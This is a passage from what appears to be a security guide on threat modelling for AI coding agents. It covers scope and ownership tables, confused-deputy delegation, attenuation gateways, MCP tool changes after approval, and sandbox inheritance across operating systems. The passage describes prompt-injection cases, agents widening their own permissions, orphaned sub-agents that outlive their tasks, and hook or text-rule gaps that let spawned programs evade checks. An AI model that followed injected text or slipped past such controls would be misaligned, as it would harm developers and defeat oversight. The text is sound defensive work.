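The second condition is necessary because two careful teams can each exclude the same risk from their threat models. Suppose the author of an MCP server assumes that the agent's sandbox will contain it, while the agent's makers, like those of Codex, leave the server to limit itself. Each threat model would say who is responsible for restricting the tool, but nothing would restrict it. A single test of the combined system, such as having the tool try to read a forbidden file, would expose the mistake.

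A small company can rely on a large vendor's sandbox or data centre without auditing it. The company needs evidence that the vendor accepts responsibility, such as a security policy and an address for reporting flaws, and it needs to test its own use of the vendor's product. If no one accepts responsibility for a part, as with an abandoned software library, the company has to cover it in its own threat model, remove it, or record that it is trusting the part at its own risk.

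In its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls agent security a responsibility shared by model developers, deployers and users, and says guidance should match the layers each of them controls. The principle is reasonable, but a threat model that only describes responsibility as shared does not identify an owner.

### Apache Magpie: the sandbox and the model provider

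Apache Magpie runs inside a third-party harness, such as Claude Code or Codex. It configures the harness's sandbox and relies on it, but its threat model excludes the sandbox's implementation and assigns any defects in it to the harness vendor. The threat model doesn't name a specific vendor because Magpie supports several harnesses, so each maintainer has to work out which vendor is responsible for the harness on their own computer.

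The project checks part of the interface. Automated tests compare the shipped sandbox settings against a required baseline. The project also treats any file that the agent can write as untrusted when a program outside the sandbox reads it. The maintainer is responsible for two remaining risks. The tests do not cover settings that a maintainer changes locally, and nothing detects at runtime that a maintainer has switched off the confirmation prompts.

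Magpie also excludes the model provider's infrastructure, because that infrastructure has its own threat model. The provider therefore holds the risk of a break-in at its data centre. The maintainer must still approve each model that may receive private material, under a contract about where the data will be stored. Magpie keeps the model's behaviour in scope, and its listed adversaries include an agent steered by outside text into running commands or widening its own permissions. This is a good division because the provider can secure its servers but cannot know which commands would be harmful on a particular maintainer's machine.

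The project also tested its exclusions by working out how the draft threat model would have classified about 40 of its old bug reports, code changes and automated alerts. Three claims in the draft would have led the project to close reports of problems it had in fact fixed. One of them listed the project's development tools as unsupported, although a test-running tool had followed file links out of the sandbox. The maintainers narrowed all three. A further review narrowed two more. One of these, the rule on dependencies, could have excluded a case where malicious code in a dependency broke through Magpie's own containment.

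Other teams could copy this test with little effort. It uses only problems somebody has already found, so it reveals little about a new kind of surface. The project also revised the claims to fit these cases, so the final version's correct handling of them all is weak evidence that it will handle the next one.

### Deep Agents: listing a component is not covering it

LangChain's *Deep Agents* is an open-source harness for building agents. Kennedy's *docs*, a draft addition to the project, maps nine components, five trust boundaries, ten data flows and six threats. The components include the sub-agent system and the local shell backend, which LangChain describes as providing "unrestricted local shell command execution". Including them avoids OpenClaw's omission, but it does not show that either is safe.

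The draft treats both components as under the framework's control. The framework does control the code that starts a command or a sub-agent, but it has less control over the command or sub-agent itself. A developer can plug in a sub-agent with its own workflow, which LangChain's maintainers may never have seen. The maintainers can cover the code that hands over the task in their threat model, but only the developer can cover what the sub-agent then does.

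Kennedy leaves the safety of the model out of scope because developers choose the model. The developer is therefore responsible for that risk, as well as for the choice of tools and sandbox. LangChain openly describes its approach as "trust the LLM" and tells developers to enforce limits in the tools or the sandbox. The main control in the draft, human approval of actions, also depends on the developer, who has to turn it on and assign an approver who understands the request.

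If the developer sells the finished agent, the customer may not know any of this. The framework's scope statement was written for developers, so the developer needs to write a separate one for the product.

### Agent Skills: an exclusion without an owner

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an open format for packaging instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Its threat model excludes attacks on the language model, flaws in the host operating system, defects in the agent's runtime (the software that loads and runs the skill), and break-ins at the model provider. It includes a skill that reaches one of these flaws, but not the flaw itself.

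The paper names no owner for the excluded parts. This is normal for research on a file format, because the researchers don't run anyone's system. A company that adopted the paper's list of threats as its own threat model would have to name the owners itself. The obvious owner of a runtime defect is the runtime's vendor.

A harder problem is behaviour that is risky but not a defect. A skill can list the tools it may use, but the skill format does not require a runtime to enforce that list. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code applies the list when it authorises tools, while Anthropic's Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) does not read it. A company that moved a skill from Claude Code to the SDK could therefore lose a restriction without either product violating the specification. The company that chose the runtime then bears the risk, and would discover it only by testing the skill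 on that runtime.

### A tool server run by another company

Suppose that in Release 2 an outside company runs both the bug tracker and the tool server that connects to it. The agent's makers cannot inspect the company's computers, so they exclude the inside of the service and name the company as its owner. They still have to cover what crosses the interface: the text the server returns, the data the agent sends, the tool descriptions, and the credential that determines what the server can do on the developer's behalf.

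The text of a bug report needs care even if the company running the tracker is honest and competent. Apache Magpie trusts that an outside service's response is authentic when it arrives over a verified encrypted connection, but treats the content as untrusted. The connection shows that the report came from the tracker, but not whether the stranger who wrote it can be trusted. Similarly, *AGATE* does not let tool descriptions or returned content authorise an action.

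The server may also change after the review. Magpie uses the latest development version of two MCP servers, so their code can change without anyone at the project approving the new version. Magpie does not promise to protect against a malicious MCP server that a maintainer has installed for their own account, so the maintainer bears that risk.

Some harm is possible even when the interface works as intended. *Agent libOS* does not claim to stop a trusted recipient from forwarding data, or to undo an outside service's irreversible actions. The safest course is to send the tracker company only data whose leak the developer could tolerate.

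### A sub-agent on a different vendor's model

Now suppose Release 3 sends code to a reviewing sub-agent that runs on a second vendor's model. Each vendor is responsible for its own infrastructure, but neither has tested the two models together. The company that joined them is therefore the only party that could plausibly be responsible for what they do in combination. The company's tests of the main model's resistance to prompt injection do not show whether the second model resists it.

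Magpie already has a similar feature, which sends code changes to other vendors' models for criticism and treats their replies as untrusted advice that a human must consider. It limits the prompt to material that the project is about to publish, but discloses that it does not limit what the reviewing agent reads in the folder it receives. Some reviewers can also read files outside that folder. Until the project decides whether to prevent or disclaim this, any report about it goes to the maintainers.

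A second vendor's agent may come with its own harness, saved login and disk access, none of which the first harness checks. *AgentKernel* identifies the same problem, since its guarantees hold only if agents have no other route to models, tools and storage. The company therefore cannot exclude the whole sub-agent as the second vendor's responsibility, and its own threat model has to cover the sub-agent's files, tools and credentials.

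A threat model must also specify how far to trust another agent's reply. *Every Component Passed Review*, slides from the 2026 TROOPERS security conference, recommends trusting another agent only as far as its worst input. If a reviewing agent has read a stranger's README, its report deserves no more trust than the README, even if the agent runs on a strong model from a second vendor.

### A scope statement for the example agent

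The statement below is for Release 3 and includes both cases. A company should mark a part as covered only after it has written down the threats and tested the controls, so the example company would first have to complete the reviews it skipped.

> **Scope of the threat model, Release 3**
>
> This threat model applies to the coding agent with its default sandbox and approval prompts on. The agent team has considered strangers who write text that the agent reads, suppliers of tampered software, intruders in connected services, and mistakes by the agent itself. The team has not considered an attacker who already controls the developer's computer account.

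| Part | Status | Who is responsible | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness and file tools | Covered | Agent team | Tests try to open files outside the project folder |
| Shell and every process it starts, including background jobs | Covered | Agent team | Tests repeat the attempt from a spawned process, during and after the turn |
| Sub-agents on either vendor's model | Covered | Agent team | Tests repeat the attempt from each kind of sub-agent |
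| Project folder, conversation history and persistent memory | Covered | Agent team | Tests plant a hostile line and look for effects in current and later sessions |
| Text from models, sub-agents, the bug tracker and the code host | Covered as untrusted input | Agent team | The harness checks every tool call, whatever text prompted it |
| Developer's operating system | Trusted by assumption | Agent team | At start-up, the harness confirms that the sandbox blocks a forbidden file and a forbidden address |
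| Developer's judgement when approving commands | Trusted by assumption | Agent team | The prompt shows the full command and the folder where it will run |
| Inside of the two model services | Excluded | The two model vendors | The harness verifies the identity of each service |
| Inside of the tool server and bug tracker | Excluded | The tracker company | The credential permits only searching and updating bug reports, and the harness stops if the list of tools changes |
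| Inside of the code host | Excluded | The code host's operator | Tests confirm that processes able to contact the host cannot read the developer's keys |

> Anyone who finds a part, actor or condition missing from this statement should assume that nobody has considered it and report it to the head of the agent team, who must give it a status before the next release.

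## Delegation to tools and sub-agents

An agent delegates when it has another component act for it, for example by calling a tool server or starting a sub-agent. The developer has already delegated to the agent by giving it a task and some permissions. A threat model needs to distinguish three amounts of authority that people often treat as one:

- Granted authority is what the agent can do directly, with its own permissions and credentials.
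- Reachable authority is everything the agent can bring about, directly or through other components.
- Needed authority is what the current task requires.

In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro use "permission" for the access someone has been granted and "authority" for the access they can reach. In their example, Bob has no permission to read a computer's password file, but Alice does, and she sends him copies. Bob can therefore read the file's contents, and his access depends on Alice's behaviour as well as on the computer's settings. Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs. Miller and Shapiro point out that the principle could refer to either permission or authority, which differ enormously. A team that applies it only to permission settings can give an agent few permissions and still leave it with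 a great deal of authority.

### A grant of two permissions and a reach of four

Suppose the developer lets the Release 2 agent read a repository (a project's stored code) and write a branch (a separate line of proposed changes). The tool server for bug reports, or tickets, has its own token, a string of characters that the bug tracker accepts as proof of permission. That token lets the server read all tickets and post comments. Leaving aside the shell and the agent's other tools, the sets are:

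- Agent's grant: {read the repository, write a branch}
- Server's token: {read all tickets, post comments}
- Agent's reach, if the server carries out every request: {read the repository, write a branch, read all tickets, post comments}

The developer now asks the agent to fix the bug in ticket 12.

| Action | Granted | Reachable | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the repository | Yes | Yes | Yes |
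| Write a branch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read all tickets | No | Yes | Only ticket 12 |
| Post comments | No | Yes | No |

In practice, the agent has more authority than its task requires. If the tracker holds 500 tickets and each counts separately, the agent can take 1,002 actions (two on the code, 500 reads and 500 comments) but needs only three. A reviewer who compared only the grant with the task would conclude that the agent has too little authority, because it has no permission of its own to read ticket 12.

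These figures assume the worst about the server. If it refused to open tickets that the developer cannot see, the agent's reach would be smaller. Miller and Shapiro describe both calculations. From permissions alone, an analyst can establish that something is impossible or that it may be possible. Knowing how the programs behave can settle some of the uncertain cases. The worst case is the safer figure to record for a server that another company runs and can change.

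A list of permissions also omits what the agent can do by combining them. An agent that can read tickets and write to branches could copy a private ticket into a branch that outsiders can read, although neither permission alone would expose the ticket. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) add in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that combining sources can reveal new facts. An assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, e-mail and contacts might infer a relationship that none of the four sources discloses on its own.

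### Hardy's confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who is not entitled to them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics and Tymshare kept its billing records. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write in that folder.

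Hardy finds a problem with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could not refuse to write in other folders, because customers had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse to write in its own folder either, because someone with legitimate access might want output there. A rule protecting only the billing file would have left the folder's other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare eventually let the compiler state whose permission it was using for each request, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of permission. The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in the system folder.

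Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and permits its use. The customer would hand over a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, and a customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands. To copy a file, "cp" receives two file names, so it needs access to any file the user might name. "cat" can do the same job using two files that the user's shell has already opened, and it needs access to nothing else.

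### How ordinary requests recreate it

Agents also receive names instead of capabilities, usually inside sentences. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee is not allowed to access the personnel database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work. If the agent runs the query, it becomes a confused deputy. Software could prevent this by checking both the employee's and the agent's permissions before each action.

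That check does not help when the request comes from text the agent has read. In the README attack, the developer is entitled to read the keys, so a check on the developer's permissions succeeds even though a stranger wrote the instruction. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case involving a sub-agent. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message requests a payment. The agent passes the payment request, but not the read-only limit, to a finance sub-agent, which has a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service can verify the credential but cannot detect that a stranger's e-mail prompted its use.

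Sub-agents are easy to mislead. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. A sub-agent therefore tends to treat its parent's message as legitimate, even if the parent is repeating text from an unknown source.

Sources differ on whether capabilities would solve the problem for agents. Surapani and colleagues argue that if each component could use only the references it had received, outside text could not make it use unrelated authority, and confused deputies could not arise. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) objects that such fixes presume a deputy that can reliably tell instructions from data, while a language model receives both through one channel. Each position holds in some cases. An agent with no reference to the billing file cannot overwrite it, whatever text it reads. But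 if an agent's task requires references to both a private ticket and a public branch, it could still follow a hostile request to copy the ticket into the branch. Capabilities therefore help most when the agent holds few of them at a time.

### Attenuation

Attenuation means narrowing authority each time one component passes it to another. A sub-agent should receive only permissions that its parent holds and its own task requires. Suppose the parent may read the repository, write a branch and read ticket 12, and it starts a sub-agent to review a change and e-mail the result to the author. The sub-agent should be allowed to read the repository. It should not be allowed to write a branch, because the task doesn't require it, or to send e-mail, because the parent doesn't have that permission.

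- Parent's grant: {read the repository, write a branch, read ticket 12}
- Needs of the review: {read the repository, send e-mail}
- Sub-agent's grant: {read the repository}

The sub-agent loses two permissions it does not need. It also cannot send the e-mail, because its parent did not have that permission to pass on. The sub-agent should report that part of the task as unfinished so that the developer can decide what to do.

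Software outside the model should compute the intersection of the parent's grant and what the task needs. A language model may have to estimate those needs, and Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt could inflate the estimate. The parent's grant would still cap the result.

Narrowing a sub-agent's permissions does not automatically limit what it can reach through its tools. If the reviewing sub-agent can call the ticket server, and the server acts on its own token, the sub-agent can still read every ticket. The server, or a checkpoint in front of it, has to apply the sub-agent's limits. If the server instead forwards the developer's own token, it holds a credential that it could misuse, and the tracker's records attribute the server's actions to the developer. In *Same Name, Different Server*, a census of the public MCP registry, Kraishan (2026) estimates that about 0.5%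 of the servers scanned forward tokens this way.

Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege at five levels. For the task of fixing ticket 12, they could look like this:

| Level | Possible limit |
|---|---|
| Tools | The agent has the ticket tool but no e-mail tool |
| Individual calls | The agent can write a branch only when the current step requires it |
| Arguments | The ticket tool accepts only ticket 12 |
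| Returned data | The server removes customers' names from the ticket |
| Delegation | The reviewing sub-agent cannot write a branch |

Delegated authority should also end with the task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes orphaned instances, in which a supervising agent stops but its sub-agents keep running. A check when the sub-agent starts would not catch this, so withdrawing a permission has to interrupt work already under way.

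### *Bounded Agents*: narrowing and checking the grant

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) proposes enforcing attenuation along a whole chain of agents by passing every tool call through a gateway, a program outside the model that holds the current grants and can refuse the call.

1. At the start of a session, the infrastructure signs a record of the permitted resources, types of action and classes of data, along with any prohibited combinations of actions. The record also states the purpose of the task.
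2. When an agent delegates, the infrastructure intersects the parent's permissions with the limits for the sub-agent's role. It adds together the prohibited combinations from both, so a sub-agent can lose permissions and gain prohibitions but never the reverse.
3. The sub-agent also inherits budgets, such as a maximum number of further delegations and a cap on irreversible actions. Whatever its parent has already spent counts against them.
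4. Before each action, the infrastructure makes six checks. The agent must have a verified identity, and the action must fit its permissions, prohibitions and budgets. The request must belong to the current task, so that nobody can replay an old one. A high-impact action needs an approval for that exact action. The audit store must be available to record the action, and the action must fit the stated purpose.
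5. If any check fails, the gateway refuses the action.

If the company prohibits combining private tickets with public branches, an agent that has read a private ticket can no longer write to a public branch in that session. Its sub-agents cannot either, because the session's history covers the whole delegation chain. If a task needs both, the person who starts the session can authorise the combination in advance.

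Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome, assuming that the list of prohibited combinations is complete and that the infrastructure checks actions one at a time. The completeness of the list matters in practice. In 544 data-theft cases from a public benchmark, every attack succeeded without protection and none succeeded with the full list, but 39.9% succeeded when Muruaga removed a single pair from the list.

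The design is weaker against harm from a single permitted action. In the benchmark's 510 cases of direct harm, 60.4% of attacks still succeeded, because the gateway does not check whether the details of a permitted call are harmful. It also keeps a separate history for each session, so an attacker can read data in one session and send it out in another. Release 3's persistent memory would make this easier. All the benchmarks are synthetic, and Muruaga, rather than an outside team, designed the adaptive attacks.

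### Signed delegation ancestry

A gateway works best when one organisation controls the whole chain. If a second company runs the reviewing sub-agent, the two companies may not share a gateway, and after an incident they may disagree about who asked for what. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes signed records that could show which company released an output and whether the other company had authorised the delegation.

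1. The software that runs the sub-agent computes a hash of its output, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text.
2. It puts the hash in a record that also identifies the parent's record, the sub-agent's position in the chain and an expiry time. A random number, valid only once, lets a verifier detect reuse.
3. Both companies sign a statement that covers the new record and a hash of the parent's record.
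4. The second company signs the completed record. The agent never holds the signing key.
5. An investigator looks up both companies' public keys in a registry, checks the signatures and recomputes the hash. The stated positions in the chain also show whether anyone has left out a record.

Unlike simpler designs, this one requires the parent's signature. If only the second company signed, a thief with its key could claim that the first company had ordered any job. Liu and Yu show that a linked list of signed records has this weakness, as does a Merkle tree, a more elaborate structure of hashes. Their two-signature design rejects the false claim unless the thief has both companies' keys. However, the first company's signing service must be online for every such delegation.

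In a live test on one machine, all 30 tasks with two-signature records passed verification, and the average time rose from 771 to 813 milliseconds. The parent signed after the sub-agent had called a tool and written its output, so the signature could not have stopped the sub-agent from acting.

| | Muruaga | Liu and Yu |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Refuse actions outside the delegation | Establish afterwards who delegated and who released the output |
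| Trusted | Identity service, policy software and settings, gateway, approval service, audit store | Software that runs the agent, signing keys, key registry, verifier |
| Untrusted | Model output, outside text, tool output, sub-agents' messages | Agents, tool output, network |
| Main gap | Harm from a permitted action | A harmful output can have a valid signature |

Neither design covers everything a program does after the shell has started it, which depends on operating-system limits.

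### *Delegation Without Trust*: what existing frameworks provide

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, compare popular agent software with a demanding standard. Even if an attacker controls everything the model writes, the agent must not be able to exceed the authority that somebody delegated to it. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents' access. They consider four adversaries:

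- One steers an agent into misusing permissions it legitimately holds, as with the confused deputy.
- One steals a token and uses it from somewhere else.
- One uses prompt injection to obtain permissions that the task does not need.
- One takes over a sub-agent that holds more authority than its task requires.

The paper derives eight requirements from these and applies them to the authorisation rules in MCP's specification and to three frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. The three frameworks meet none of the requirements by default and are vulnerable to all four adversaries, while MCP does somewhat better.

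| Requirement | MCP's default rules |
|---|---|
| Trace every delegation to a person's grant | Partial |
| Only narrow authority when passing it on | None |
| Tie each credential to one program, so that a thief cannot use it | Partial |
| Issue short-lived credentials | Full |
| Replace keys automatically | Partial |
| Withdraw authority promptly everywhere | Partial |
| Keep a tamper-evident record of actions | None |
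| Decide permissions outside the model | Partial |

MCP offers partial protection against stolen tokens because each token works with only one server. It remains open to the other three adversaries.

The evidence behind these results is uneven. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a real LangGraph workflow, with a script in place of the model, and saw calls outside the agent's task go through. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code that runs tools, and for MCP they read the specification. Their MCP ratings also involve some judgement. A second table contradicts the first by giving MCP no credit for replacing keys or withdrawing authority, and partial credit for keeping records.

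None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, so the lack of these controls is not a bug, but a company building on one has to add them itself. A separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which Dantuluri and Sundi cite, also found that LangChain and LangGraph do not check each call's actual arguments by default. The LangGraph result is therefore the best supported of the four.

Dantuluri and Sundi propose a broker that issues each sub-agent a narrower token and checks every call. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent with the main agent's token could reach all 8,100 available actions, while one behind the broker could reach 1.5 on average. This difference is largely due to the set-up, because the shared token covered every action and each sub-agent's task covered only one or two. The broker also blocked the confused deputy in testing, but it could not block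 misuse within the sub-agent's task. Muruaga's 60.4% suggests that such misuse is common. Dantuluri and Sundi have not yet connected the broker to the frameworks or tested it with a live model.

### Tools that change after approval

A developer who approves a tool usually relies on its description, which also goes into the model's prompt. If the tool's provider later changes the description or the code, the developer's approval applies to a version that is no longer in use. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls such a change a rug pull when it is malicious. Examples include redirecting requests to a different server and making a series of small changes that each look harmless. According to the catalogue, MCP clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) attributes the exposure to MCP's lack of any way to pin a description to a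 version.

Of the 8,900 servers in Kraishan's census with more than one published version, 40.6% had silently changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Of these, 370 had moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Half of the servers that changed anything first did so within a day of publication.

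The census could not count changes to tool definitions, because the registry does not record them. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed a registry for 89 days but observed only its text, not the live tools. Kraishan's scanner found no obvious hidden instructions in any of the 14,353 servers whose code it checked, though it would have missed disguised ones. There is therefore good evidence that approved servers change, but little evidence of how often anyone changes one maliciously.

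*ProbeID* (2026) measured behaviour by sending identical requests to tools on 16 servers at intervals over 77 days. Seven tools' responses changed while the recorded server versions stayed the same, so a constant version number is poor evidence of constant behaviour. A changed response is also poor evidence of an attack, since one of the seven tools reports current conditions and its answers presumably ought to change. In simulated rug pulls, a verification step reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

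Kraishan recommends that client software remember each server's host and a fingerprint of its package, and alert the user to any change. The same method works for tool descriptions. Under the Release 3 scope statement, the harness stops if the list of tools changes. It should also stop if a description, an input format or the server's address changes. These checks would not detect new code behind an unchanged description on a remote server, so the server's token still needs narrow permissions.

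### Trusted tools misused through another server

Suppose the developer adds a second tool server that searches public documentation. It has no access to code or tickets, so a review of it alone would raise few concerns. But its replies enter the same prompt as the ticket tools. If the model follows a malicious instruction in a reply, the instruction's author could cause any of the four actions within the agent's reach, two through the agent's own permissions and two by having the ticket server use its token, much as Bob could read the password file through Alice.

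*MCPThreatHive* describes attacks of this kind, in which every tool is legitimate and the harm comes from combining them. It also reports research showing that a tool's description can bias the model towards choosing it over a trusted alternative. MCP's rule that a token works with only one server does not prevent either problem, because the agent sends the right token to the right server, and the ticket server receives an ordinary request from its usual client.

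For each server, a threat model should therefore record which other tools are available in the same session. The company can then separate the risky combinations, for example by giving documentation search to a sub-agent that has no ticket or branch permissions. The parent still needs to treat the sub-agent's answer as untrusted and keep its own permissions narrow.

### Whether narrow grants stop useful work

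Agents are useful partly because they find steps that nobody planned. If an agent discovers halfway through a repair that it needs a second repository, it cannot finish with a grant that covers only one. Surapani and colleagues also warn that too many approval requests lead people to approve mechanically or to grant broad, lasting permissions. A very strict system could therefore be less secure than a moderately strict one.

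In Muruaga's tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, the agent completed fewer tasks with the gateway in place. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 84% of tasks, averaged over all 949 test cases. Completion fell by 8.6 percentage points to about 76% with the gateway and simulated human approval, and by 13.9 points to about 70% when the gateway refused every action that needed approval. Completion of travel tasks did not fall when approval was available, but completion of banking tasks fell from 68.8% to 58.8%. Real approvers are slower than simulated ones and sometimes wrong, so the loss could be greater in normal use. Finer categories of action might reduce it, because the gateway would refuse fewer legitimate calls.

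Whether this loss is acceptable depends on what the agent could otherwise do. Losing about a tenth of completed tasks is a large loss for an agent that summarises public documents, but a reasonable one for an agent that can move money. The objection is persuasive against permissions that nobody can extend during a task, but it is a weaker argument for granting every permission at the start, since most tasks will not need most of them.

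*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly argues that an agent should work out helpful steps for itself but should not assume authority it was not given. The survey recommends permissions that are narrow, temporary and revocable, and approval requests that describe what an action will actually do. Surapani and colleagues would reserve human approval for high-risk actions such as payments and deletions, and allow low-risk reads with a narrow token and a log. The agent fixing ticket 12 could then read the whole repository without asking, but write only to its own branch. If it needed a second repository, it would request that repository by name, and the permission would expire when the task ended.

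## Spawned processes and the limits they inherit

A permission that expires when a task ends does not stop a program the task left running. The harness can check a command before it starts, but the command then runs as an ordinary program and can start other programs without the harness checking them. Only the operating system can limit all of them. A threat model for an agent with a shell therefore needs to record which limits pass from one program to the next, and which programs do not inherit them.

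### From one command to four programs

Suppose the Release 1 agent needs a library and calls the shell tool with the command "npm install". npm is a package manager, which downloads libraries and any libraries they depend on. A package's author can include an install script that prepares the library for use on the developer's computer.

1. The harness compares "npm install" with its rules, permits it and starts the shell inside the sandbox.
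2. The shell starts npm.
3. npm downloads the packages and starts one package's install script.
4. The install script starts a compiler to build part of the library.

| Program | Who chose it | Can the harness's check see it? | Does the sandbox limit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | The harness's developers | Yes | Yes |
| npm | The language model | Yes, in the text of the command | Yes |
| Install script | The package's author | No | Yes |
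| Compiler | The install script | No | Yes |

A developer who approves this command sees two words but accepts whatever code the packages contain. NVIDIA's red team explains in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) that an application can inspect a tool call and its arguments, but cannot observe or control what happens once a new process takes over. Attackers exploit this by using a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one. Operating system limits apply regardless of how a process starts.

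A rule that matches the text of a command can miss other programs that the command starts. For example, Claude Code lets developers list commands that should run outside the sandbox, and Anthropic warns that an entry for Docker does not match a script that calls Docker internally. This mismatch is harmless because the script stays in the sandbox. But if a rule forbade Docker by matching text, it would miss the same script, and the script would run.

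Codex lets developers add hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at set points, such as just before a tool call. OpenAI's *Hooks* describes the pre-call hook as a guardrail rather than a complete boundary, because it misses some shell calls and the agent can often do the same work with another tool. The hook can also fail open. If it returns an instruction to ask the developer, which Codex does not yet support at that point, Codex reports an error and continues with the call.

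The sandbox has the opposite weakness, since it limits every program but does not take a program's purpose into account. It lets the install script change any file in the project folder, just as it lets the agent. If the developer later runs one of those files in an ordinary terminal, it runs outside the sandbox. A team therefore still needs the check on the tool call, for example to refuse packages from unknown sources, but should not expect that check to contain a package once it has been allowed.

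### What a child process inherits

A program that another program starts is called its child. The child inherits four properties that matter for a threat model.

| Property | What the child receives | What this means for the install script |
|---|---|---|
| User identity | The parent's user account, unless the system marks the program to run as someone else | It can open the developer's files wherever the sandbox permits |
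| Environment variables | A copy of the parent's, unless the parent changes them | It can read any password or token stored there |
| Open files | On Linux and macOS, the parent's open files, except those marked to close. On Windows, only files that the parent chooses to pass on | It may be able to use a file that it could not open itself |
| Restrictions | The parent's sandbox limits | It cannot shed them by starting another program |

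A spawned process inherits authority as well as restrictions, so an install script can receive a valid token even when its sandbox works perfectly. The token usually arrives through environment variables, which are named pieces of text that a program receives when it starts. Developers often put tokens in them to avoid writing the tokens to disk. According to NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, this is reasonable when only the owner's code runs in the environment. However, an agent that can run commands can print every variable, including the tokens.

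Claude Code can remove chosen environment variables before each sandboxed command runs and block access to chosen files. Anthropic supplies no list of credentials, so these settings protect only what the developer names. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Codex has a comparable setting for environment variables. An example in OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* includes only two, the list of folders that hold programs and the location of the user's home folder.

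Claude Code can also mask a credential. The command receives a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real value on requests to approved hosts. A hostile install script cannot copy the real credential, but it could presumably still use it during the session by sending a request with the placeholder to an approved host. The threat model should therefore record a masked credential as usable but not readable.

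According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the hosted version of Codex installs a project's dependencies during a setup phase with network access and deletes the configured secrets before the agent starts. But packages' install scripts usually run during installation, so unless OpenAI keeps the secrets from those scripts, a malicious package could have access to both the secrets and the network.

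Operating systems generally check permission when a program opens a file, not each time it reads or writes. If the harness opens a log or credential file and then starts a restricted child process without closing the file, the child may be able to use it despite the restriction. The threat model should list what the harness has open when it starts the shell.

### Linux and macOS

Linux sandboxes combine several mechanisms, each covering a different kind of action. All of them apply to a process's future children, and a child can add restrictions but not remove them.

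- The flag no_new_privs stops a process from gaining privileges by starting a program such as sudo, which normally runs with an administrator's rights. It does not restrict files or network connections. An ordinary process must set it before using seccomp or Landlock.
- seccomp filters system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. A filter can block a whole kind of request, such as opening a network connection. It cannot read the file name in a request, so it cannot confine a program to one folder.
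- Landlock lets a process give up access to files and folders and, on newer kernels, to some network ports. Files that the process opened beforehand remain usable. The kernel's version determines which restrictions are available, so the threat model has to record it.

Codex and Claude Code both use bubblewrap, a tool that gives a command its own view of the file system and its own network. Codex adds seccomp by default. In Claude Code, the seccomp filter is optional and blocks Unix sockets (connections between programs on the same computer). One of Codex's commands for testing the sandbox has the alias "landlock", although OpenAI lists bubblewrap and seccomp as the default on Linux. A reviewer who inferred the mechanism from that alias would probably describe the wrong one.

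On macOS, both products use Seatbelt, which applies a profile of permitted operations to a process and its children. Codex runs each command through Apple's sandbox-exec program with a profile for the chosen mode. Apple has long marked sandbox-exec as deprecated, so a team that depends on it should record the macOS version it tested on and repeat the test after each system update.

All these mechanisms share the kernel with the rest of the computer. NVIDIA points out that agents run arbitrary code by design, which exposes the kernel to that code, and recommends a virtual machine with its own kernel. A company that uses a lighter sandbox should list the kernel as a component it assumes it can trust.

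### Why Codex needed its own sandbox on Windows

OpenAI's *Sandbox* states that Git, package managers and test runners inherit the same boundaries as the command that started them. Wiesen writes more generally in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that "every descendant process stays inside the same boundary". When he joined the Codex team in September 2025, this was not yet true on Windows, where users had to approve nearly every command or let the agent run without restrictions.

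Wiesen considered three existing Windows features. AppContainer isolates applications whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent's needs are not. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, separate from the developer's real files and tools, and the Home editions of Windows lack it. Integrity levels, which rank programs and files by trust, would have opened the project folder to every low-trust program on the computer, not just Codex.

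His first design used a write-restricted token. Windows attaches a token to each process to record its identity and privileges. With a write-restricted token, Windows allows a write only if the user has permission and at least one identity on a second list in the token does too. OpenAI created an artificial identity for that list and gave it write access to the project folder, except for Git's data and Codex's own settings. A command could then run as the developer without being able to write everywhere the developer can.

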